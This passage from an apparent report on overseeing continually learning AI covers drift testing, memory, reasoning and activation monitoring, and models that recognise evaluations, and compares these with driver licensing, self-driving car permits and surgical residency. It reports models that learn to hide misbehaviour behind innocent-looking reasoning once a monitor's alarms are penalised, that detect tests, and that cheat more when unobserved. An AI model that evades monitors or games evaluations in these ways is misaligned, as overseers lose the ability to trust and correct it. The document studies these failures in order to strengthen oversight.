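the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. Suppose two versions each refuse 100 of 1,000 test requests. The refusal rate hasn't changed. But if the new version answers 30 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 30 that the old one answered, D is 6 percent, and someone can read those 60 requests to see what happened.

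D does not measure harm, since some of the changes may be improvements. It also stays at zero if a system answers the same medical questions as before but now gets them wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well and testing every update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one.

A model's answers can vary randomly even when the model hasn't changed. In a study that Kaplan cites, unchanged OpenAI models gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases when researchers asked the same thing again. A developer therefore needs to know D for two runs of the same version before interpreting D for two different versions.

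### How many probes, and how many false alarms

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in bad answers from 2 to 4 percent. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real change of this size 80 percent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, the number of probes for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

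Here this comes to 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. Smaller changes take many more probes.

| Change in the rate of bad answers | Probes for each version |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 percent | 1,140 |
| 2 to 3 percent | 3,820 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 percent | 4,050 |
| 2 to 2.1 percent | 315,000 |

These figures assume that every probe is an independent question. Six wordings of one question provide less information than six different questions, and in Kaplan's data this made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. Giving both versions the same probes can reduce the number needed. If only 3 percent of answers change between good and bad, about 580 probes are enough to detect the two-point rise.

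Cursor's five-hour cycle produces 144 versions a month. At that pace, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will give about seven false alarms a month even if the model never gets worse. Kaplan's results are a good reason to test each tendency separately, but testing seven would produce about 50 false alarms a month, and a developer who stopped the model's learning for each one would rarely have learning switched on.

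One solution is to repeat the test with fresh probes after every alarm. For a single tendency, that reduces false alarms to about one every three months. It also lowers the chance of catching a real two-point rise at any one checkpoint from 80 to 64 percent. This seems a reasonable trade, because a lasting fault will still be there at the next checkpoint.

Repeating the test does not help with slow drift, which Cursor's release gate could also miss. If the rate of bad answers rises by 0.1 percentage points with every version, it doubles from 2 to 4 percent in 20 versions, or just over four days, and no single step is large enough for 1,140 probes to detect reliably. The developer therefore also needs to compare each version with a fixed reference, preferably the version that went through full safety testing. Rerunning the reference each time is best, because Kaplan found that an unchanged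 model's scores could differ by up to 3 points between servers. Oxford Martin AIGI suggests using such a comparison to send a model back for evaluation automatically if it moves too far from its tested state.

Testing 144 versions a month with 1,140 probes each produces about 164,000 answers. This takes little compute if the answers are short, but far more if every probe is a coding task with dozens of steps. All 1,140 probes also have to finish before the next version is due.

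### Monitoring memories

Probes sample what a system does in test situations. Overseers can also watch what it stores, what it writes while reasoning and what happens inside the network. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts about these methods for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, many of them involving features of current systems that may not last. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

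A note that people can read may still be unreliable. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. *MemAudit* (2026) warns that a larger and more structured memory store can be harder to audit without clearly helping the agent. Taylor and colleagues expect that future systems may store memories as vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read.

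Abbas and colleagues would treat memory like any other sensitive database, with rules about what the system may write, a record of where each item came from, expiry dates and a way to delete items. New information would go into memory first. The developer would move it into the weights only after it had proved stable, and would then test the model for lost abilities. This would slow learning, but it would give overseers a chance to read what the system had learned while it was still stored as text.

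### Monitoring reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Taylor and colleagues consider this text currently the most informative thing to monitor. Continual learning could make it less useful. A monitor tuned on the released version may raise alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss new faults.

The language a model reasons in can also change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school maths, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They showed other models part of the reasoning and asked them to guess the answer. For two of the three models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. Runs that started from the same model also became harder for each other to follow, so they had drifted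 in different directions. The third model mostly had to learn when to stop writing, and its language hardly drifted. This suggests that reasoning is most likely to become unreadable when a model learns something truly new, which is the purpose of continual learning.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But the proof doesn't show how much reward a developer would lose in practice, and the drift it requires could be entirely in the answers. The experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, so they don't show how quickly a large commercial model would become unreadable.

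A developer could make matters worse by using the monitor's alarms as a training signal. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. A system that keeps learning after deployment could learn to do the same if alarms lowered its rewards.

Reasoning can also hide drift without any deception. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. Its self-interest score was only about 1 point below that of a copy trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 points below when reasoning was off. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so a monitor reading it would have found little wrong. Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing models with and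 without it.

### Monitoring internal activity

Researchers can look inside a network for patterns of activity that accompany a trait, and measure how far training moves the model along them. In Kaplan's experiment, these readings showed the drift that reasoning had hidden. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the reading for power-seeking moved 71 percent as far as it did when all of it was.

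The readings also change in response to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it afterwards, yet the advice did not make the model act more self-interested. An alarm based on this reading would go off constantly in a system that was learning ordinary things. Kaplan's solution is to compare the model with a copy trained on a similar amount of harmless data, but a developer with a live system would have to keep producing new copies.

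Oxford Martin AIGI hopes that researchers will eventually identify the parts of a network responsible for refusals and check that those parts still work after every batch of updates. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts, and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But present methods mostly describe networks that don't change. Taylor and colleagues report that some companies have begun using simple internal monitors in their products, but that more advanced methods are not yet ready for broad use in safety-critical work.

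### Models that recognise tests

A weakness of all behavioural tests is that a model may notice it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they notice, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

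It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results, including one in which adding or removing such remarks from a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

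This may explain a result from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) gave the model a task that invited cheating, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When the prompt also mentioned a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The added line mentioned the test's purpose as well as its existence, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's findings. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

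Anthropic has also looked for awareness of being tested inside its models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic, with some justification, for giving little indication of whether those choices were better or worse as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it so often remarked that it was being tested.

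AI judges gave Kaplan's probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, so models recognising the tests probably didn't distort those results. But Kaplan did not study models that deliberately hide drift, and suggests guarding against them with readings of a model's internals and probes drawn unpredictably from real use.

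If a system keeps learning, the difference between how it behaves in tests and in real use can change over time. The model might get better at recognising a fixed set of probes and keep passing them while its work for users got worse. Comparing it with a reference version on the same probes would not reveal this. OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. This requires someone to judge real cases as well as test answers, and the right decision is often harder to establish in real cases.

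## Graduated driver licensing

Licensing authorities also rely on tests that may not match real driving. A 16-year-old can drive carefully beside an examiner and recklessly at midnight with friends in the car. Graduated driver licensing therefore adds a period before the full licence in which new drivers start in fairly safe conditions and move on to riskier ones in stages.

### Three stages

Teenagers in the United States and Canada had three to ten times as many crashes per mile as older drivers, according to *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a review for Cochrane, which publishes summaries of health research. The two most likely causes were inexperience and immaturity. Drivers with formal training did not clearly crash less, and several studies linked driver education to more crashes, perhaps because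 the courses put more young people on the road.

The idea of graduated licensing dates from the 1970s, but it spread slowly. A 1999 review found an evaluation of only one programme, New Zealand's, which had cut injury crashes among teenage drivers by 7 to 8 percent. By 2011, nearly every US state and Canadian province had a three-stage programme.

| Stage | What the driver may do | Typical conditions |
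|---|---|---|
| Learner | Drive with a licensed adult in the car | A minimum period before moving on |
| Intermediate, or restricted | Drive alone in lower-risk conditions | Limits on night driving, passengers and alcohol |
| Full | Drive under the ordinary traffic laws | None beyond those laws |

Programmes vary a lot, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, rates them from good to poor. In the version of its scale that Russell and colleagues used, a good programme made learners hold their permit for at least six months. Until the age of 17, it also banned either unsupervised driving from some time before midnight or extra passengers unless a supervisor was in the car. A programme with only one of these elements could still count as marginal. Some places also make progress depend on conduct, by limiting the violations, crashes or demerit points a driver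 may collect in the intermediate stage.

### How well it works

The 34 studies in the Cochrane review compared crash rates in a state or country before and after a new graduated licensing law, or compared places with and without one. In such comparisons, a general improvement in road safety can look like an effect of the law, so many of the studies used older drivers as a control group. Nobody has run a large trial that assigned some teenagers to graduated licensing and others to the old system.

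In one of them, crashes among 16-year-olds fell from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people, a drop of 34 percent. But crashes among people aged 25 and over fell by 13 percent in the same period, and the new law didn't apply to most of them. Russell and colleagues subtracted the second drop from the first and credited the programme with the remaining 21 percentage points.

With this adjustment, the typical (median) programme reduced crashes per head among 16-year-olds by 11 percent in its first year and 15.5 percent by the last year studied. The review's abstract gives the 15.5 percent as a first-year figure, but the detailed results assign it to the later period. For all teenage drivers, the reductions were 5.5 and 9.5 percent. The studies differed too much to pool into one estimate, and about half did not correct statistically for other influences on crashes. Still, nearly all the results show reductions,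 in places with different laws and levels of enforcement.

Russell and colleagues could not determine which restrictions do the most good, but American studies of fatal crashes give a partial answer. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared state laws between 1996 and 2007, using drivers aged 30 to 59 as the control group. Compared with laws rated poor, fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 percent lower under laws rated good and 11 percent lower under laws rated fair. *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health of three studies it funded, reported 8 to 14 percent fewer fatal crashes at ages 16 and 17. The reductions were largest in states that also had other restrictions on young drivers, such as limits on night driving and teenage passengers.

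Most of this research looked at the youngest drivers. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten and colleagues, 2011) followed the effect to age 19, using fatal crashes in every state from 1986 to 2007. It compared periods when a state had a strong programme, which limited both night driving and passengers, with periods when it had neither limit. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer fatal crashes under the strong programmes.

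| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year, all periods | Rate ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |
| 16 to 19 | – | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

At the average rates in the table, that comes to about seven fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 people at 16, and between five and six more at 18. The increase at 18 is barely statistically significant. But the combined figure is compatible with no effect, so the strong programmes may have postponed many deaths instead of preventing them.

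### Better drivers or less driving?

Graduated licensing could work by giving beginners safe practice, or by keeping them off the road at the most dangerous times. We can't tell which from crash rates per head, because a law that makes teenagers wait six months longer for a licence will reduce crashes per head even if nobody drives any better.

Rates per licensed driver remove the effect of that delay. Among 16-year-olds, the median adjusted reduction in the first year was 36 percent, but it came from only three studies, whose results ranged from a 73 percent fall to a 27 percent rise. For all teenagers, two studies found reductions of 11 and 19 percent. So delay probably isn't the whole explanation. But curfews also reduce how much licensed drivers drive at night, which would lower their crash rate even if they had learned nothing.

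The result at 18 counts against the idea that the programme teaches lasting lessons, since drivers who had learned more under supervision should crash less once the limits end. Masten and colleagues left the cause for later research, and other explanations are possible. In most of the United States the rules apply only to people under 18, so some teenagers may wait until they turn 18 and start driving with no supervised practice. Others may have gone through the programme but driven at night and with a car full of friends for the first time at 18. Ontario's rules apply to new drivers of every age, so teenagers there can't avoid them by waiting.

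There is good evidence that the limits protect 16-year-olds while they apply, but much weaker evidence that people leave the programme as better drivers.

### Can a car gain from practice?

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued that a self-driving car should have to pass a licensing test, because manufacturers used different sensors, maps and software, and nobody had tested the cars thoroughly in conditions such as snow. But they thought the usual reason for graduated licensing did not apply. A teenager who practises on quiet roads becomes a somewhat better driver on busy ones, whereas a car either has the hardware and software for snow or lacks them, and driving in sunshine will not add them.

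They made one exception, for a car that its manufacturer trusted in all conditions except darkness and snow. The car could take a test for the other conditions and get a provisional licence that excluded those two. After an upgrade, it could take the unrestricted test. The stages here depend on what the engineers have finished, and the car gains nothing from waiting between them.

Fortune (2015), reporting on the paper, remarked that machine learning could change this, and it partly does for software that learns while it drives. Practice in rain might well improve the software's driving in fog, but it cannot make a camera see through snow. Learning can also do harm. Bosch's maintenance model had to learn new products without getting worse at the old ones, and agents that stored memories of harmless work became less careful. A month of sunny driving could improve the software's driving in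 snow, worsen it or leave it unchanged, and only a test in snow would show which.

Sivak and Schoettle's advice to test each new set of conditions therefore still applies, but it is not enough for a car that keeps learning. Such a car could lose its ability to drive in snow over the summer, whereas their fixed car would keep that ability until the next software update. The learning car would need retesting in conditions it had already passed.

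Learning also complicates the question of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to break traffic rules. Schmitz, in *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*, retells a case from Sivak and Schoettle's paper in which a Google car entered a roundabout among aggressive drivers and kept circling because that seemed safest. Human drivers bend the rules in such situations, and Sivak and Schoettle asked whether manufacturers should be allowed to program cars to do the same. A learning car could pick up the habit without being programmed to, if it were rewarded for quick journeys and few complaints.

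### Drug trials and driving exams as models

London and Danks, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, took drug approval as their model. Their 2018 conference paper, *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that authorities approve vehicles and drivers in different ways. A brake has to meet a fixed standard in known conditions. A driver takes a short test, and the examiner assumes that an ordinary person will cope with whatever else comes up. A self-driving car has to recognise for itself what kind of situation it is in, and neither method tests that well. A new drug raises a similar difficulty, because doctors don't fully know when or why it works.

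They proposed three phases:

1. In early testing, the developer uses simulations and closed tracks to find out where the car fails.
2. In transitional testing, the car drives on real roads under close watch, starting in ideal conditions and moving to harder ones that the testers choose on purpose.
3. In confirmatory testing, engineers supervise the car in its intended use and log every intervention, and monitoring continues after approval.

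A regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration would approve the car only for the conditions in which it had met the standard. It could also demand the developer's data and order changes later. London and Danks give little weight to claims such as two million miles without an accident, because the total doesn't show what situations the car faced.

The approval would cover a vehicle's hardware, its software and where it operates. A truck that carries parcels between an airport and a few depots is a different case from the same truck delivering to any address in a city, even with identical hardware and software. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any of these changes, including the software.

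That rule makes sense for a product with occasional updates, but not for one that changes as often as Cursor's Composer. The rule would need a threshold for how much change matters, and drift tests could help set it.

London and Danks themselves address two other objections. The first is that their system would slow development, which they accept because crashes injure people and buyers can't judge the risk. The second is that it would subject pedestrians and other drivers to an experiment they never agreed to join. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator with the power to stop a test is better than none. They say little about how to establish such a regulator over the opposition of the companies that would bear its costs.

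Others prefer something closer to an ordinary driving test. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) proposed step-by-step certification with outside review, modelled on licences for pilots and commercial drivers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Fortune (2024) that any company ready for large-scale deployment should easily pass a basic national test, though no test would prevent every crash. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that a familiar routine like a driving exam may build more trust than a technical checklist. They may be right, but the public can also trust an exam that measures the wrong things. People know roughly what a driving test shows about a person, and they may wrongly assume it shows the same about a machine that fails in different ways.

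Germany has begun trying out such an exam. *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* (Komarov, 2026) reported that on 11 June 2026 EDGAR, a research vehicle built by the Technical University of Munich, drove a route through Berlin three times while three independent teams from the TÜV inspection organisations assessed the test method. Repeating the drive can show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan asked models every question twice for the same reason. According to All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions*, the TÜV Association's president said such drives can assess how reliably a vehicle detects its surroundings and interprets traffic.

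### California's permits

California already licenses self-driving vehicles in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the stages for ordinary cars, with the number of permit holders in October and November from California DMV (2026).

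| Permit | Main condition for getting it | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions similar to the intended roads | 26 |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | 6 |
| Deployment | 50,000 test miles at the previous stage | 4 |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. A company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

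The minimum mileage is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. A company that drove 50,000 miles without a serious crash could still have a true rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. Some companies drive far more than the minimum. Waymo drove over 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides, according to CBT News.

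Like a teenager's restricted licence, the permits allow driving only under certain conditions. WeRide may test without a driver only in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day and at up to 50 miles an hour. Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system only on certain freeways and highways, by day and at up to 40 miles an hour.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires fresh approval for changes that include a new area, a new type of road, different hours, a new vehicle model, and a top speed more than 15 miles an hour above the one on the permit. The company usually has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. The speed rule helps guard against slow drift because it measures the increase from the approved permit, so a company can't get around it with a series of small steps.

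New software is not on the list. Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV asks companies applying for a testing permit for the software version of each test vehicle. After deployment, the company must promise to update the driving software when safety or a change in traffic law requires it, and it largely checks those updates itself. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a vehicle has autonomous functions that the company didn't disclose. That might catch a car that had learned something new, but not one that had slowly become less cautious where it was already allowed to drive.

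California can also move a company back a stage. Instead of suspending a permit, the DMV can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a human in the vehicle again. To have the limits lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

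These powers depend on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect her underneath and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts that Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut it down. California requires deployed vehicles to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the robotaxi made its worst error, dragging the pedestrian, after the impact.

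### Using the idea for software that learns

Limits on operating conditions would suit a learning AI system well. CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, could start with a few hundred users, work only on copies of their programs, and run only when an engineer was available to check the results. Its developer could then relax these limits one at a time before giving it more dangerous work. But driving is more or less one task, while a general assistant performs thousands, and good results on one are weak evidence of good results on another. Surgical training, where a resident gains independence task by task, may therefore be the closer model.

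Companies can also enforce such limits better than parents can. A teenager can ignore a curfew, whereas California makes manufacturers certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions. A learning system needs such limits in a part that learning can't change. For example, if CodeBot has only learned not to use its password for a customer's live database, further training might undo that, but it won't give CodeBot a password it doesn't have.

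The waiting period does not transfer well to AI systems, because it works partly by giving people time to mature. A 16-year-old who hardly drives for six months will probably still be a little less impulsive at the end, but software does not improve just because time passes. A developer should instead require a certain amount of supervised work in the relevant conditions, and give most weight to work done by recent versions.

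Granting a full licence permanently also depends on maturity. Most drivers stay mature after they get one, but a learning system can lose its caution in any update. California's testing permits for autonomous vehicles expire after two years, while its deployment permits have no end date. For a system that keeps learning, the final permit needs regular renewal at least as much as the earlier ones do.

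A driving licence also covers one person, whereas a permit covers a whole fleet. A fleet permit suits copies that all learn together, as long as any restriction applies to all of them, but not copies that each learn from their own owner.

A developer that restricts a system will see fewer incidents simply because the system does less. The developer should therefore count harmful acts per thousand tasks of the same kind, and keep counting after it lifts the limits. Masten and colleagues found the extra deaths at age 18 only because they kept studying drivers whom the restrictions no longer covered.

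## Supervision of surgical residents

An American general surgeon trains for five years after medical school as a resident, a qualified doctor who treats patients under supervision. Residents become competent by operating, so hospitals have to let them operate before they are competent. Sutskever's eager student would pose the same problem for its overseers, because it would be released to learn a job by doing it. In surgery, a fully trained surgeon called the attending stays responsible for the patient and gives the resident more freedom with each kind of task as the resident gets better at it.

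### Supervision levels and case numbers

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules that residency programmes must follow. Its *General Surgery including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels of supervision.

| Level | What the attending does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is physically present for the key parts of the operation or consultation |
| Indirect | Does not watch, but is immediately available to give advice or come in person |
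| Oversight | Reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback |

First-year residents start under direct supervision. Each programme lists the tasks that require it and records when a resident has shown enough competence to do them with less supervision. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) lets each specialty's review committee decide whether an attending can supervise directly over a video link. Some specialties allow this, but the surgical rules do not include it.

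The right level of supervision depends on the patient as well as the resident. A resident who can remove a healthy young patient's appendix with the attending down the corridor may need the attending in the room when the patient is frail. Programmes must specify in advance when a resident has to contact the attending, and residents must know the limits of their authority. At every level of supervision, the attending is ultimately responsible for the patient's care.

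ACGME also requires residents to complete at least 850 major operations in five years, including 200 as chief resident in the final stage and 25 in which they guide a junior colleague. ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers for General Surgery Residents and Credit Role* (2019) sets minimums by category, including 85 operations on the gallbladder and bile ducts, 40 on the appendix and 5 on the pancreas. To count as the surgeon, a resident must play a significant part in diagnosing the patient, choosing and performing the operation, and caring for the patient before and after it. Assisting another surgeon does not count towards the 850.

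Most residents probably get far more practice than this at common operations, but not at rare ones. According to Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025), the programme's graduates averaged 1,117 major operations, including 152 on the gallbladder and bile ducts but only 5 on the pancreas, the required minimum. A general AI assistant would also get uneven practice, with thousands of routine requests for every dangerous one.

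After residency, surgeons take two examinations to become certified by the American Board of Surgery, a separate body from ACGME. The board's *Booklet of Information* says the certificate does not imply competence in the full range of complex procedures, and leaves local bodies, such as hospitals, to decide who may perform which operations. ACGME also uses the examinations to check residency programmes. A programme meets the standard if at least 80 percent of its graduates pass at the first attempt, or if its pass rate is above the lowest 5 percent of programmes in the specialty.

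### Entrustment, one task at a time

Case numbers measure how often a resident has done an operation but not how well. In July 2023 the American Board of Surgery therefore introduced a programme based on entrustable professional activities, which the Board defines as directly observable units of a physician's work. Managing gallbladder disease is one such activity. Entrustment is a recorded decision that a learner may do a specific task under a specified level of supervision.

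Surgeons rate residents on a four-point scale: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready. *Wisconsin Surgery Leads the Way on Entrustable Professional Activities* (University of Wisconsin Department of Surgery, 2026) describes the rating process at Wisconsin. After a case, the attending and the resident use a phone app to select the level of supervision that the resident's work showed. Every six months, a committee with at least three faculty members uses the accumulated ratings, called microassessments, rather than any single one, to make a formal decision on each activity. From 2028, the American Board of Surgery will use these decisions when residents apply to take its first examination.

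In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, for example, the surgeon inserts a camera and instruments through small cuts, finds the duct and artery that serve the gallbladder, clips and cuts them, and frees the organ from the liver. The worst common mistake is to cut the main bile duct, which can look like the gallbladder's smaller duct.

At first, the resident may hold the camera while the attending operates. Under direct supervision, the resident operates, and the attending is present for the key parts, such as identifying the duct. A resident ready for indirect supervision can do the operation with the attending nearby but not watching. Before graduating, every resident must show that they can manage common problems, including gallbladder disease, under indirect supervision or oversight. The new surgeon then passes the two examinations, gets permission from a hospital, and removes gallbladders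 without supervision.

The activity also covers more than the operation. A resident can be skilled with the instruments but poor at deciding who needs surgery, so the committee records a separate decision for each phase of care. A similar record for CodeBot could let it fix bugs on its own while an engineer still approves its decisions about which changes to release.

### Results from the entrustment programme

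Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) report the latest national results in *The Path to Independence*. They analysed 186,242 microassessments of 9,966 residents at 344 programmes between July 2023 and July 2025, focusing on the 58,914 that concerned operations. For each activity, they looked for the year of training in which more than half of the residents had an average rating of "indirect supervision" or "practice ready". They left out residents with only one rating for the activity.

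| Operations for | Year of training | Share of residents at the two upper levels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue infection | 2 | 56.9 percent |
| Skin tumours | 3 | 78.1 percent |
| Appendicitis | 3 | 65.3 percent |
| Gallbladder disease | 3 | 52.5 percent |
| Colon disease | 4 | 81.6 percent |
| Groin hernia | 4 | 81.4 percent |
| Thyroid or parathyroid disease | 4 | 66.7 percent |

The differences between activities support giving residents independence by task instead of by year. Halfway through training, nearly half of the rated residents still needed closer supervision to remove a gallbladder. Diaconescu and colleagues suggest using such figures as benchmarks, so that programmes can find residents who are falling behind and help them sooner.

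The ratings cover only a small part of residents' work. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025), an account of the programme's first year, reports an average of 9.25 microassessments per resident. About six of these were for operations, while a resident who does the minimum of 850 operations in five years averages 170 a year. Some institutions submitted a single microassessment and one submitted 1,525. There were 10,770 microassessments for gallbladder disease but 131 for severe pancreatitis, which is rarer and more dangerous.

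### How ready are graduates?

The best-known measurement of residents' readiness comes from *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* (George et al., 2017). In that study, 444 attending surgeons at 14 programmes rated 536 residents immediately after 10,130 operations. For operations that the American Board of Surgery considers core to the specialty, the share of ratings at "practice ready" or above rose from 12.3 percent in the first year of residency to 77.1 percent in the last.

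Residents were still improving during that last year, so George and colleagues also estimated their performance at its end. The results were good for trainees but less reassuring for surgeons about to work alone. In the final week of training, a typical resident had a 90.5 percent chance of a competent rating for an average core operation on an average patient. The chance was 84.6 percent for a more complex patient and below 80 percent for the harder core operations.

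The attendings also recorded how much help they gave. In the last six months of training, residents worked almost independently in only 33.3 percent of the rated cases of five common operations, including gallbladder removal. In the other two-thirds, attendings still gave noticeable help to residents who would soon have none. Some of those residents may have been able to manage alone, but because they had help, these cases didn't show whether they could.

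Giving residents more freedom would be easier to justify if their patients did just as well. *The Influence of Resident Involvement on Surgical Outcomes* (Raval et al., 2011) found slightly more complications but slightly fewer deaths when a resident took part in an operation. *Association Between Operative Autonomy of Surgical Residents and Patient Outcomes* (Oliver et al., 2022) examined independence more directly and found that patients in American veterans' hospitals did not die more often when the resident operated without the attending's hands-on help. But attendings choose which patients to entrust to a resident, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for that choice. The results suggest that attendings choose well, but they don't show that residents could safely have operated on the other patients without that help.

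No comparable evidence yet shows that the new entrustment ratings predict patient outcomes, which *Research Agenda for Entrustable Professional Activities Among US Surgical Specialties* lists among the subjects that still need study. The American Board of Surgery's *EPA Annotated Bibliography* includes a 2020 study in which ratings for gallbladder removal matched residents' twice-yearly evaluations. The match shows some consistency, but faculty who misjudge a resident in one assessment could make the same mistake in the other.

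### Lenient ratings and late interventions

An attending may find it hard to give a low rating to a resident in person, especially when they will work together again the next day. The people involved also decide which cases to rate, so a bad operation may never enter the record. Bias could affect both the ratings and the residents' chances to practice. If an attending trusts one resident less for no good reason, that resident gets less practice and may end up less skilled, which would seem to confirm the attending's first impression. The research agenda also lists bias as an open question.

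These checks can miss someone unfit to practise. In a lecture on surgical assessment, Lipman (2026) cited highly publicised cases of catastrophic incompetence as evidence that a surgeon can finish accredited training and be certified while still dangerously unprepared.

Attendings also have to decide when to take over. A resident can cut the wrong duct in a second, so an attending who waits for a clear mistake will step in too late. An attending who takes over at the first hesitation protects the patient but keeps the resident from learning to recover from difficulties, which surgeons must be able to do when they work alone. Under indirect supervision, the attending may not know that anything is wrong until the resident calls, and the residents who most need help may be the worst at noticing that they need it.

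ACGME requires programmes to set out in advance when a resident must call a supervisor. This is useful because such a rule does not depend on the resident's confidence. Developers could build a similar rule into a part of an AI system that learning can't change. For example, a service that prescribes acne drugs could send every pregnant patient to a physician, because some of those drugs are unsafe in pregnancy.

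### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to relax supervision of medical AI in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from certain state rules for a trial period, an arrangement it calls regulatory mitigation. Two of these trials let an AI system handle prescriptions.

The first pilot began early in 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The second pilot started in October with Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. The AI can choose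 only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
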